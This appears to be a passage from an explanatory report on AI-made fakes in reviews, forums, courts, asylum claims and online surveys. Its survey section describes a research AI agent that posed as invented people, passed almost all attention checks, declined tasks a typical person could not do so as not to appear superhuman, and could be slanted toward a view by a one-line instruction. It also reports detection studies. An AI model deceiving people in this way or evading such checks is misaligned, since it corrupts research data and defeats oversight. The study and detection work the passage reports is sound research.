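Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for manipulation without using a detector. Among 13.8 million reviews on Trustpilot, a site for rating businesses, they compared unverified reviews with verified ones, which Trustpilot has linked to a confirmed transaction or experience. In the week after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices, unverified reviews became slightly more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. New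 models accounted for most of the effect. The researchers suggest that firms were using AI to attack competitors. But better models also make it easier for real customers who are angry to write complaints, and these customers may be less likely to have a verified link. The method measures only short-term changes in reviews that survived Trustpilot's filters, so it can't estimate the total amount of manipulation.

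*How generative AI is changing the volume and tone of consumer reviews* (Miller, 2026) describes a study in which hotel reviews became fewer, shorter and less opinionated during Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023. Honest use could also explain this result, since losing the tool would have slowed down real guests as well as fakers.

Removal totals are a poor substitute for any of these estimates. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that in 2024 Trustpilot removed about 4.5 million reviews, 7% of its total, and Amazon blocked or removed more than 275 million fakes. Those totals don't separate AI-written fakes from human-written ones, and they rise when a platform gets better at detecting fakes.

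### What each measure can establish

A platform can ask whether a user account belongs to a person, whether that person is distinct from the people behind other user accounts, and whether the person had the experience described. Most measures help answer at most one of these questions.

| Measure | A person? | A distinct person? | Had the experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age and history | Weak evidence, as old accounts are for sale | No | Sometimes, if old posts mention it |
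| Verified purchase | Usually, since somebody paid | No, one buyer can use several accounts | Shows the purchase, not what followed |
| Verified employment | Usually | Usually, if each employee gets one account | Shows the job, not the allegation |
| Face or fingerprint unlock | Some evidence | No | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes, when issued | Yes, if the issuer checks properly | No |
| AI or bot label | Identifies declared bots only | No | No |
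| Moderator rules | Only if moderators check | Only if moderators check | Only if they ask for proof |
| Limits on reach | No | No | No, but fewer people see a fake |

Marketers have a reason to get around these measures because Reddit is among the sources that chatbots cite most, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found upvotes on sale for two cents each and calculated that about 40 cents' worth could lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. Brands can also buy old accounts.

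Verifying a purchase is the closest a platform can come to verifying the experience itself. A clinic-rating site could send each patient a single-use link after an appointment, which would keep out people who never attended. The link wouldn't confirm what the doctor said, and if the clinic sends the links, it may leave out patients who looked unhappy. Sellers can also pay people to buy a product and praise it. TechRadar, in what appears to be an account of Pangram's Amazon study, reports that 93% of the suspected AI reviews carried the "verified purchase" badge. If 93% of human reviews carry it too, the badge can't help anyone tell AI writing from human writing, but it was never meant to do that and can still be useful.

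Rules and labels work mainly on people who intend to comply. The subreddit r/changemyview already banned undisclosed AI, and the Zurich researchers knowingly broke the rule. But a clear rule lets moderators remove an account without proving that its story is false.

Limiting a post's reach helps even when nobody can tell whether its story is true. A forum could keep posts from new accounts out of its recommendations for two days while moderators review them. That would have slowed the food delivery hoax, which came from a new account. It would also slow a genuine whistleblower, who has good reason to open a new account, so a delay is easier to defend than a ban.

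### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital token that lets people prove they are distinct humans without giving their names. Designs vary, but the patient could use one on her health forum like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks her identity once and confirms that she doesn't already have a credential.
2. Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it, much as someone might sign through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper.
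3. When she joins the forum, her phone sends a mathematical proof that it holds a number the issuer signed. The proof reveals neither the number nor the signature.
4. The phone also combines the secret with the forum's name to produce a code. She gets the same code every time she uses that forum, so a second account would give itself away. Other sites get different codes, which nobody can match without the secret.

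The forum learns that a new member has a credential and no other account there. The issuer knows the person's name but not which sites they use. Their internet address or the details in their posts may still identify them. They can also open more than one account if the forum accepts several issuers that don't check with one another.

None of these steps verifies what happened at the appointment. A real, distinct patient can still invent the doctor's remark and have an LLM write every word. She can also rent out her account. If people charge £20 for that, someone who wants a hundred invented patients has to find a hundred willing people and pay them £2,000 in total. Without these steps, the accounts might cost almost nothing. But someone with a grudge against one clinic needs only one account and can use their own.

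The credential prevents a banned member from returning under a new name. People who rent out their accounts also risk losing access, which should raise the rental price. The Zurich team would have needed 34 people's credentials to run its 34 accounts.

### What Reddit and other platforms have adopted

Reddit has not gone that far. In March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said it would ask accounts to prove that a human was behind them only in "rare" cases where they seemed "fishy". Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* lists the methods as Face ID and passkeys, which are login keys stored on a device. Either can show that somebody unlocked a phone, but the same person can do that for many accounts. Reddit was also considering World ID, which scans people with an orb-shaped device and comes from a company run by Sam Altman. In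 November, Novaknown reported that Reddit still checked only suspicious accounts.

Government identity documents are a last resort. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) reports that age-verification laws may require them in Britain, Australia and some American states. Huffman says he wants to confirm that there is a person behind an account, "not who that person is".

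Reddit began labelling the profiles of permitted bots "[App]" on 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). It has offered verified profiles to brands, publishers and creators since late 2025. Reddit also limits the reach of posts whose popularity is faked. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026), its AI tools remove nearly two million fake votes a day and have cut users' exposure to spam by 20%.

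None of this tests whether a story is true, and Reddit doesn't claim that it does. Social Media Today quotes Huffman describing conversation on the site as "always real (or at least, really creative writing)". Amazon and Trustpilot go further in checking reviewers' experience by marking reviews they can connect to a transaction. They can do this because a sale leaves a record with the platform or a third party, but grief and most illnesses leave no record that a forum could safely ask to see.

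### Support groups that depend on anonymity

Invented members can be especially harmful in a support group. Ibrahim and Zaki cite research in which people rated the same supportive message as less helpful once they knew it came from AI. A member loses something when she learns that the widow who comforted her never existed, even if the advice was sound.

But people also use these groups to say things they can't say anywhere else. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, 20 of them invented. An identity check that removes 18 of the invented members but drives away 10% of the honest ones would lose the group 98 real people. They would probably include the people with the most to fear, such as someone whose violent partner controls her phone and passport.

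Requiring a long account history also discourages people from opening a separate account for one painful subject, and it leaves more material for anyone who wants to profile them, as the Zurich researchers profiled users. Ibrahim and Zaki decided against tracking individual accounts because their sample included grief, abuse-survivor and crisis forums, where tracking could expose people's identities. A personhood credential could let people keep separate accounts if the code also depended on the month, so that each person could open one new account a month. It would still exclude anyone who couldn't get a credential or didn't trust the issuer.

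Support groups could leave ordinary posting open and require stronger checks only for members who ask for money, offer treatment or want to message vulnerable people privately. Someone posing as a widow just for sympathy would still get through, but if they started a fundraiser, they would have to show a moderator or a charity some evidence that the funeral took place.

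## How can true accounts be protected from being dismissed as fake?

A support group can lose true accounts when it drives honest members away or when readers decide that a real person doesn't exist. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes two cases in which people wrongly dismissed something real as AI.

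On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic.

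Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old from northern Gaza displaced by the war, went online to raise money to feed his family. Users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being AI-generated because the embroidered words on his blanket were garbled, but mass-produced blankets often carry misspelled English as decoration. Ismail spent hours arguing that he was a real person.

The doubters had some reason for suspicion in both cases. The Iranian state has lied about its own abuses for decades, so readers had good reason to look for a source other than the minister. But that history did little to show that software had made the picture. Garbled lettering was once common in AI images, but how much it counts against a picture depends on how often it appears in genuine ones. Anyone who had seen blankets with such lettering on a market stall would have given it little weight.

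Disbelief can also be physically dangerous. During the attacks on Iran in June 2025, some Iranians assumed their government was exaggerating the death toll until they saw the consequences themselves. Many also distrusted Israel's evacuation warnings. Some of these warnings were vague or inaccurate, and AI-generated alerts circulated alongside the official ones.

### A liar's gain and a speaker's loss

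Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can call it fake and hope to be believed. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend in 2019 and pointed out that teaching the public about deepfakes makes such denials more plausible.

Testimonial injustice, an older problem, occurs when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about, for example, the speaker's race, sex or accent. The philosopher Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker, who wrote about monitoring speakers) described it in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. Her main example is Tom Robinson, a Black man in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird* whose truthful testimony a white jury rejects. On her account, a hearer who underrates a speaker through an innocent mistake has not committed this injustice.

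A liar's dividend requires someone who gains from a false denial, even if the audience is unprejudiced, whereas testimonial injustice requires a prejudiced hearer and can happen without anyone lying. Both can occur together, as when a manager falsely calls a migrant cleaner's recording a deepfake and colleagues agree because they already think migrants make things up.

Ismail's case doesn't clearly fit either description. As far as anyone knows, his accusers weren't covering up anything of their own. They made a careless mistake if they would have doubted any fundraiser with a garbled blanket, but they did him an injustice in Fricker's sense if they looked for faults because he was a Palestinian asking for money. Either way, he had to do the same work to defend himself.

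Penalizing baseless denials can reduce the liar's dividend, but it won't correct a prejudice that affects how people judge a speaker's account. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a lawyer's complaint is true but at 1 to 4 for a cleaner's, only because of the cleaner's accent. If both show a screenshot with a likelihood ratio of 2, the reader ends at 67% for the lawyer and 33% for the cleaner, even though the reader gave both screenshots the same weight. Fricker's remedy is for hearers to notice when prejudice may have lowered their opinion of a speaker and to raise it again, which here means correcting the cleaner's starting odds.

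### Does crying fake work?

For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments in 2021 and 2022 with 15,287 American adults to test whether false denials help politicians. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake. In one version the politician stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and in another the politician blamed political opponents.

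Both replies to written reports raised support for the politician compared with silence, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations across four experiments. If support follows a bell curve, a random person who saw a reply would be more supportive than a random person who didn't about 55% of the time. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile.

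Video was harder to deny. Three of the four tests showed no significant gain in support. In the fourth, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

It is less clear that the replies worked by making people doubt the story. Three experiments found no significant effect on belief. In the last experiment, Schiff and colleagues asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words. About 44% of people who saw no reply believed it, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw one.

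Some of the liar's dividend may also have little to do with AI, since liars could always issue plain denials. In an experiment that compared replies, calling the story misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did, but by only 0.06 more than a plain denial, and the second gap could easily be due to chance. A fact-check could eliminate the gain.

These video tests date from before anyone could generate a convincing clip by typing a description. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a newer test from early 2024, with a German sample of 182 people. Participants watched genuine clips of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology from the politician or the politician's false statement that the clip was a deepfake.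 On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after calling the clip a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 after apologising.

That large gap contradicts the earlier results less than it seems to. Schiff and colleagues compared denying a video with staying silent, whereas an apology admits the offence, so part of the gap is probably due to the admission itself. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that greater suspicion of the video accounted for only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point difference.

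People can also dismiss a true record as fake when no one has denied it. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025), participants often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

All these experiments concern politicians, who have supporters and opponents before any scandal breaks. A doctor accused by a patient on a forum usually has neither. But the patient's complaint is in writing, and denial worked best against written accounts. Some people who call evidence fake are telling the truth. Schiff and colleagues suggest that a politician who rebuts an actual deepfake may find it equally hard to persuade people.

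### The dividend as a probability

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* contains a model of how far an honest viewer should doubt a genuine recording. The viewer sees a political recording that has no signature and that a detector has passed. The probability that it is genuine is:

*(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]*

Here π is the share of recordings that are synthetic, c is the share of genuine recordings that are signed, s is the share of synthetic recordings the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. The liar's dividend is one minus this probability.

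Suppose 300 of 1,000 unsigned recordings are synthetic. A detector that catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings passes 665 genuine ones and 90 fakes, so a recording that passes is 88% likely to be genuine. If only 100 of the 1,000 were synthetic, that likelihood would be 97%. With 300 synthetic recordings, a detector that caught 90% of fakes would raise it from 88% to 96%.

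Now suppose people sign 90% of the genuine recordings, leaving 70 of the 700 unsigned. About 67 of those pass the weaker detector, along with the same 90 fakes, so an unsigned recording that passes is 42% likely to be genuine. The better detector raises this only to 69%.

| Synthetic share of recordings | No genuine recordings signed | Half signed | 90% signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 97% | 93% | 74% |
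| 3 in 10 | 88% | 79% | 42% |
| 1 in 2 | 76% | 61% | 24% |

*Probability that an unsigned recording is genuine after it passes the weaker detector.*

*Data Governance* presents this fall as an intended effect of signing, because it gives people a reason to sign. An article from Poynter (2026), a journalism institute, likewise predicts that once signing is normal, audiences will treat a missing signature as a reason to be sceptical.

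That is reasonable for a political campaign with modern cameras but unfair to a witness with an old phone. The model uses one signing rate for everybody. Suppose only 5% of people filming in a war zone have phones that sign recordings, while the share of fakes stays at 3 in 10. With the better detector, an unsigned recording from the war zone is still 95% likely to be genuine, compared with 69% for recordings in general. Viewers should therefore consider how many honest people in someone's position could have signed before they hold a missing signature against that person.

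The model also assumes that nobody can forge a signature, although a photographer has already made a camera sign an AI-generated image, and that viewers change their minds when the evidence changes. *Data Governance* cites evidence that voters mostly don't. If so, fakes matter less because they persuade people than because they give people an excuse to reject what is real. Poynter describes a similar case from early 2026. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, a video surfaced of an earlier encounter between him and immigration authorities, and many people online insisted that it was AI-generated.

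### What a court requires before a jury sees a recording

When a recording's authenticity is in doubt, a judge still has to rule on whether the jury may see it. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to conclude that it is what the party claims. Duncan Levin, a former federal prosecutor who is now a defence lawyer, told Harvard Law Today that this has never been especially hard. Someone may recognise the scene in a photograph or the voice on a tape, or a record may show who has handled an item since the police collected it. The jury then decides how much to believe.

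Voice recognition shows the weakness of this test. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Audrey Mitchell describes *USA v. Khalilian*, in which the defence argued that a recording of threats could be a deepfake. Prosecutors offered to call someone who knew the defendant's voice, and the judge replied, "That's probably enough to get it in." But a good clone would sound right to that witness too, so recognising the voice does little to show that the recording is real.

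Courts have already received fakes. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California case, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a video as a real person's testimony. *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, by Heaton, Cleary and Navin, reports that Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness's face barely moved, the cuts were strange and mannerisms seemed to repeat. She concluded that the video was AI-generated and dismissed the case. She could tell by eye because the fake was crude, but judges can't count on spotting more convincing ones, like the version Heaton, Cleary and Navin made with a popular consumer AI model.

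A fabricated record can also lead officials to disbelieve a true denial. Heaton and colleagues mention a woman in Florida who spent two days in jail after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate text messages from her. Prosecutors dropped the charges eight months later. A rule that made it very hard to call evidence fake would have harmed her further.

Courts have handled unfounded claims of fakery inconsistently. Tesla wouldn't confirm that a video of Elon Musk discussing its Autopilot software was real, arguing that famous people are targets for deepfakes. The judge objected that this argument would let any celebrity disown recorded statements. But in the trial of Guy Reffitt over the attack on the US Capitol, the judge let a defence lawyer ask an FBI agent whether AI might have altered a video of Reffitt, although the lawyer had no evidence for this.

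### Should the challenger have to show grounds first?

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a new federal rule of evidence, Rule 901(c), with two steps. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the item would have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

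Suppose the patient had recorded her doctor and sued the clinic. Under the present rule, she could testify that she made the recording, and the jury would probably hear it. Under the draft, the clinic couldn't change that just by calling the recording a deepfake. It would need specific evidence, such as phone records that placed her elsewhere. If it had such evidence, her testimony alone would ordinarily not be enough, and she might need the original file, the phone and an expert to examine them.

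The draft's explanatory note also covers lawyers who tell jurors that they can't trust anything they see. Judges can already stop this. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easily anyone can fake a text message, because the defence hadn't tried to connect the demonstration to the messages in the case. In 2021, a court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant because the defence lawyer had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without basis.

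The committee decided in May 2026 not to amend Rule 901 for now. It had found few cases that involved deepfakes, and only fifteen judges in a survey said they had dealt with the issue. It is keeping the draft ready in case the problem grows. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, by the advocacy group LCJ, describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the draft is needed and on Rule 707, a separate draft about the reliability of evidence that everyone agrees AI produced. Amending the federal rules takes about three years, according to Mitchell, so the low threshold still applies whatever the committee heard at the symposium.

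An invented example shows how the choice of rule affects the number of fakes accepted and genuine recordings rejected. Suppose parties offer 1,000 recordings, of which 50 are fabricated, and their opponents challenge all 50 fakes and 300 genuine recordings. All 1,000 meet the present threshold. If a party has to prove that a recording is authentic, 60% of genuine recordings and 10% of fakes pass. Some genuine recordings fail because honest people can't afford an expert or no longer have the original. Suppose also that challengers can show specific grounds against 80% of the fakes but only 10% of the genuine recordings they challenge.

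| Rule | Genuine recordings excluded | Fakes admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Present low threshold | 0 | 50 |
| Full proof after any challenge | 120 | 5 |
| Full proof only after the challenger shows grounds | 12 | 14 |

The two-step rule works well here because showing grounds is much easier against a fake than against a genuine recording. If fakes became so good that challengers could show grounds against only 20% of them, the court would admit 41 fakes, only slightly fewer than under the present rule, and would still exclude 12 genuine recordings.

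In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) expect fakes that nobody can distinguish from genuine recordings, but they think courts can cope. Courts have always heard witnesses who might be lying, and they test testimony through opposing lawyers and the surrounding facts. Jurors can treat a video the same way, by asking who made it, who kept it and what else supports it. This argument is convincing for a trial with competent lawyers on both sides, but less reassuring for people who represent themselves, like the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, or for a tenant who has one video and can't pay anyone to test the landlord's denial.

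### A proposal for the International Criminal Court

The stakes of both errors are even higher in war crimes trials, where a phone video may survive when the witnesses don't. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, proposes a procedure for the International Criminal Court (ICC), which has yet to decide a fully developed objection of this kind. It has three stages:

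1. The party offering a recording explains where it came from, who preserved it and how, in as much detail as its importance to the case deserves.
2. A party who suspects AI gives a concrete reason, such as a missing original, inconsistent versions or a detector alert about a particular segment. "Videos can be deepfaked" isn't enough, and neither is a missing signature.
3. The judges choose a proportionate response. They might order access to the original, hear an expert, ask for corroboration or give the recording less weight. Excluding it should be exceptional.

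At the second stage, the challenger needs only a reason for a closer look, whereas the American draft requires evidence that could support a finding of fabrication. Dashti requires so little because the Rome Statute, the Court's founding treaty, forbids judges to make an accused person disprove the case. An accused who can't give a concrete reason can still argue that the recording deserves little weight, and the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Dashti requires even less when the other side holds the original file, because a challenger can't point to a flaw in metadata they haven't seen.

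Dashti's example is the Court's 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, which relied partly on social media videos of executions. The videos predate Content Credentials, so their lack of a signature shouldn't count for or against them. The procedure can't detect events staged for a real camera, and answering even a weak objection takes time and money. But it would stop a commander from discrediting a well-supported video just by mentioning AI.

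Levin goes further for criminal trials in general, arguing that prosecutors should have to authenticate a disputed recording their case depends on more rigorously than courts have often required, because the state is trying to imprison someone. Levin also warns that jurors who distrust all recordings may reject a genuine one that shows a defendant is innocent.

### When the applicant has no documents

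Asylum officials often have to judge accounts without supporting documents, because many people leave home without papers and someone fleeing the police can hardly ask them for a record of a beating. Under the United Nations refugee agency's handbook, officials should therefore give applicants who appear credible the benefit of the doubt unless there are good reasons not to. They should do this only after obtaining and checking the available evidence, and the account must be coherent, plausible and consistent with generally known facts.

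European Union law contains a similar rule. An applicant's unsupported statements can be accepted if, among other conditions, the applicant has made a genuine effort to support the claim and has explained why documents are missing. American law is stricter. Testimony alone can be enough if it is credible, persuasive and specific, but a judge may ask for supporting evidence that the applicant could reasonably obtain. The judge may also hold an inconsistency against the applicant even if it does not concern a central part of the claim.

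The argument for giving people the benefit of the doubt is that rejecting a true account can do more harm than accepting a false one. If refusing a real refugee does nine times as much harm as admitting someone with an invented story, an official should accept any account that is more than 10% likely to be true. A criminal court that considers it nine times worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one should convict only when guilt is more than 90% likely. The figure of nine is arbitrary, and no asylum system states its rule this way, but the comparison shows why the same unsupported statement may reasonably be enough to grant someone protection but not enough to send anyone to prison.

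LLMs weaken this approach because they can easily produce coherent, plausible accounts, while real refugees may muddle dates, especially after trauma or through an interpreter. An official who relies on a smooth account may therefore accept a coached liar and refuse an honest applicant. It is harder to prepare for live questions about places and routines when the answers are checked against independent information about the country. Small mistakes about dates should count for little, because truthful people make them too.

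| Rule | Person offering the account or recording | Person who doubts it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 901 today | Enough for a reasonable juror to accept it | Can dispute it before the jury | Jurors see fakes |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Proof that it is probably authentic, once the challenger has shown grounds | Evidence that could support a finding of fabrication | Honest people can't afford the proof, and the best fakes escape challenge |
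| Dashti's ICC proposal | An explanation of its origin and handling | A concrete reason | Weak objections use up time, and genuine footage with a patchy history loses weight |
| Benefit of the doubt in asylum cases | A coherent, plausible account and a genuine effort to support it | Good reasons for disbelief | Polished inventions succeed, and muddled true accounts fail |

### Outside the courtroom

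Most accusations of fakery never reach a judge, but forums and newsrooms could also require accusers to give a specific reason. For example, a moderator could remove comments that only say "AI" under a personal story and keep those that point to something others can check. That would discourage idle accusations without protecting invented stories from scrutiny.

It wouldn't have protected Ismail by itself, because his accusers did give a reason. He also needed a quick way to settle the question. A journalist or aid worker could have spoken to him on video, asked to see the blanket from another angle and contacted someone who knew him in Gaza, then said publicly what they had confirmed. Because AI can now fake a live face, the call alone might not have convinced people, but a statement from a named person who had checked several things would have been hard to dismiss. Ismail could then have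 pointed each new accuser to that statement instead of starting again. The check would have established only that he existed and was where he said he was, so donors would still have had to decide whether to trust him with their money.

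## Are online survey answers still evidence about people?

The patient on the forum also claimed that her clinic treats all its heavier patients badly. Checking her own appointment can't settle that, but a survey of the clinic's patients might. Surveys consist of self-reports, and researchers rarely check any single answer. They rely on most people answering honestly and on the mistakes of the rest roughly cancelling out. Many researchers now buy their answers from a survey panel, a pool of people a company recruits to take paid online surveys. Anyone on a panel can get answers from a chatbot or let an AI agent take the whole survey.

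### Three ways AI can answer a survey

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, separate three things that they think researchers have confused:

- A person takes the survey but gets help from an LLM, usually with questions that need a written answer.
- A person gives the survey's link to an AI agent, which fills in everything.
- AI agents hold accounts on a survey panel and take one survey after another, with no human involved and without the company noticing.

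A laboratory test can show that an agent is able to complete a survey, but finding out how often that happens on real panels, or whether agents can keep accounts there for months, requires evidence from the panels themselves. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026. Andrew Gordon, who co-wrote it, works for the panel company Prolific, and his co-author David Rothschild used to advise the company.

### An agent that passed almost every check

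The reply addressed *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025). Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini model. For each run, he gave it an invented person's age, education, income and politics. The agent answered as that person, kept its answers consistent, and imitated how a person works through a web page.

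Westwood tested an AI agent on 20 attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them should get right, and repeated each one 300 times. The agent passed 99.8% of the 6,000 trials. It never claimed an impossible experience, such as a visit to the moon. It also declined about 98% of tasks that are easy for an LLM and hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. Its main slip was naming 75% of state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers too good for a typical person. Much stronger models have come out since, so there is little doubt that AI can pass such tests.

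He also showed that a one-sentence instruction could slant the answers. The agent normally named China as America's main military rival 86% of the time. When he told it never to answer in a way that was negative toward China, it did so only 12% of the time.

Westwood then calculated how many false answers would have changed who was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed the leader, and 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

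These numbers are small because the race was close. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other side reverse it, whether people or AI write them. AI mainly lowers the price of those answers. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reports that each AI answer cost about five cents, while people typically earn $1.50 per survey. Fifty-two answers would cost $2.60 instead of $78. That saving would hardly matter to a foreign government, but it would matter more to someone who takes surveys for the money and could keep $1.45 each time.

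### Taking one survey or joining a panel

Westwood tested his agent on his own surveys. Leib Litman, who co-founded the survey company CloudResearch, compares this to taking money from a piggy bank rather than a bank vault, in Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Rothschild and colleagues point out that companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep a history for each member, check devices, and look for odd patterns across accounts. They also object that Westwood withheld his code, which prevents others from testing his results. Publishing it, however, would have given fraudsters a working tool.

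Westwood accepts that an attacker would need accounts and would have to get into the sample. Suppose a panel has 200,000 members and invites them at random until 1,600 have answered. To get 52 false answers into the sample, an attacker would need about 6,500 accounts if agents and people accept invitations equally often, or about 1,300 if agents always accept and only one person in five does. Needing that many accounts is a serious obstacle to changing a particular poll, but a much smaller one to collecting fees, since a single account on any survey is enough for that.

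Neither Westwood nor the reply shows whether agents have infiltrated panels. Companies that sell access to real people have an interest in saying their checks work.

### Looking for agents on real platforms

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, they flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses in twelve of the samples and about 16% of the 400 responses in the other, which came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A newer version of the study gives 11% to 16% for Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the work and employs two of the authors.

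The study relied on a tool Prolific had built to recognise non-human activity. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys that AI had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. With samples that small, the true rate of either error could still be as high as about 2.4%. The AI surveys came from only five agents, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the tool would catch an agent designed to evade it. Westwood, who turned down an invitation to join the study, objects that outsiders can't test the tool. The study's participants all had high approval ratings from earlier work, so agents may be more common among less established accounts.

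The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When the researchers ran three chatbots through the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon concludes that the tool had mostly caught old-fashioned scripted bots. That is reasonable, but the flagged responses can't show what the tool missed. The chatbots' good results also support Westwood's point about what AI can do.

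Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found higher figures in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They designed tests that separated three AI agents from people whose identity they had verified, then used the tests on seven platforms. The failure rate was 2.4% for people tested in person and between 6% and 41% for online respondents, depending on the platform. The Association for Psychological Science reports rates of 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on MTurk. The study's abstract names no funder.

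A failed test doesn't prove that an agent took the survey. If every agent fails and people at home fail as often as people in the laboratory, a 6% failure rate means that about 3.7% of respondents are agents. But people at home are probably more distracted, and if 5% of them fail, only about 1% of respondents are agents, which would match Prolific's own result. Distraction can hardly explain MTurk's 40% failure rate, because more than a third of the human workers would have to fail.

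### Many supposed bots were people

In 2022 two psychologists, Webb and Tangney, reported that fewer than 3% of the responses in their MTurk sample came from humans. Litman and his colleagues suspected that the bad answers came from people, and tested this in studies between 2018 and 2023.

Litman and his colleagues showed pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English to MTurk workers with a history of poor answers. Of these workers, 96% chose the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. They also said yes more often than no, as people may do to qualify for more surveys, and guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, a well-known human bias. When a response looked like a bot's, the researchers invited the respondent to a video interview and found that the respondent was a person, often one who spoke little English. Litman also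 found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk accounts.

Litman's company sells survey samples and screening, so he has a financial interest in the answer. The interviews are still good evidence, because a scripted bot from those years couldn't have held a conversation on camera. They can't rule out bots among the respondents who didn't turn up, but the vocabulary test is also evidence against bots.

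This evidence will be harder to reproduce. Poor English used to help researchers identify workers with limited English, but CloudResearch notes that such a worker can now use an LLM to write fluent, relevant answers, so a polished answer may come from the same worker.

### How often people ask an LLM for help

The best evidence on how often people use AI to answer online surveys comes from their own chat histories. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) uses chats and survey records shared by 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The records cover 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT contributed to an answer in 1% of them, and that share did not detectably rise over the period.

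Yet 68% of the workers had used it at least once. The two figures are consistent because the workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each. Only 5% of workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. Much higher estimates often count people instead of submissions. In a survey described by Stanford GSB, about a third of some 800 Prolific users said they had used an LLM at least sometimes on questions that needed a written answer.

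People also seem to underreport using AI to complete studies. Sehgal and colleagues asked another group of Prolific workers directly whether they had ever done so, and 11% said yes. They gave others a list of statements and asked only how many were true, so that nobody had to admit to a particular one. Only some lists included the statement about AI, and the difference between the average counts implied that 14% had used it. About 63% of the workers in this survey used ChatGPT at least weekly. If those weekly users behaved like the 408 people who shared their chats, at least 43% of the whole group should have said yes. Either the 408 were unusual, or many of the workers surveyed had forgotten using AI or didn't admit it.

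The 1% could be too low, because three-quarters of the 408 workers also used other AI services whose records the researchers didn't have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the group used ChatGPT often. The researchers found that workers got paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the instructions had clearly banned AI. They declare no competing interests, and their funders included Schmidt Sciences and the Walton Family Foundation.

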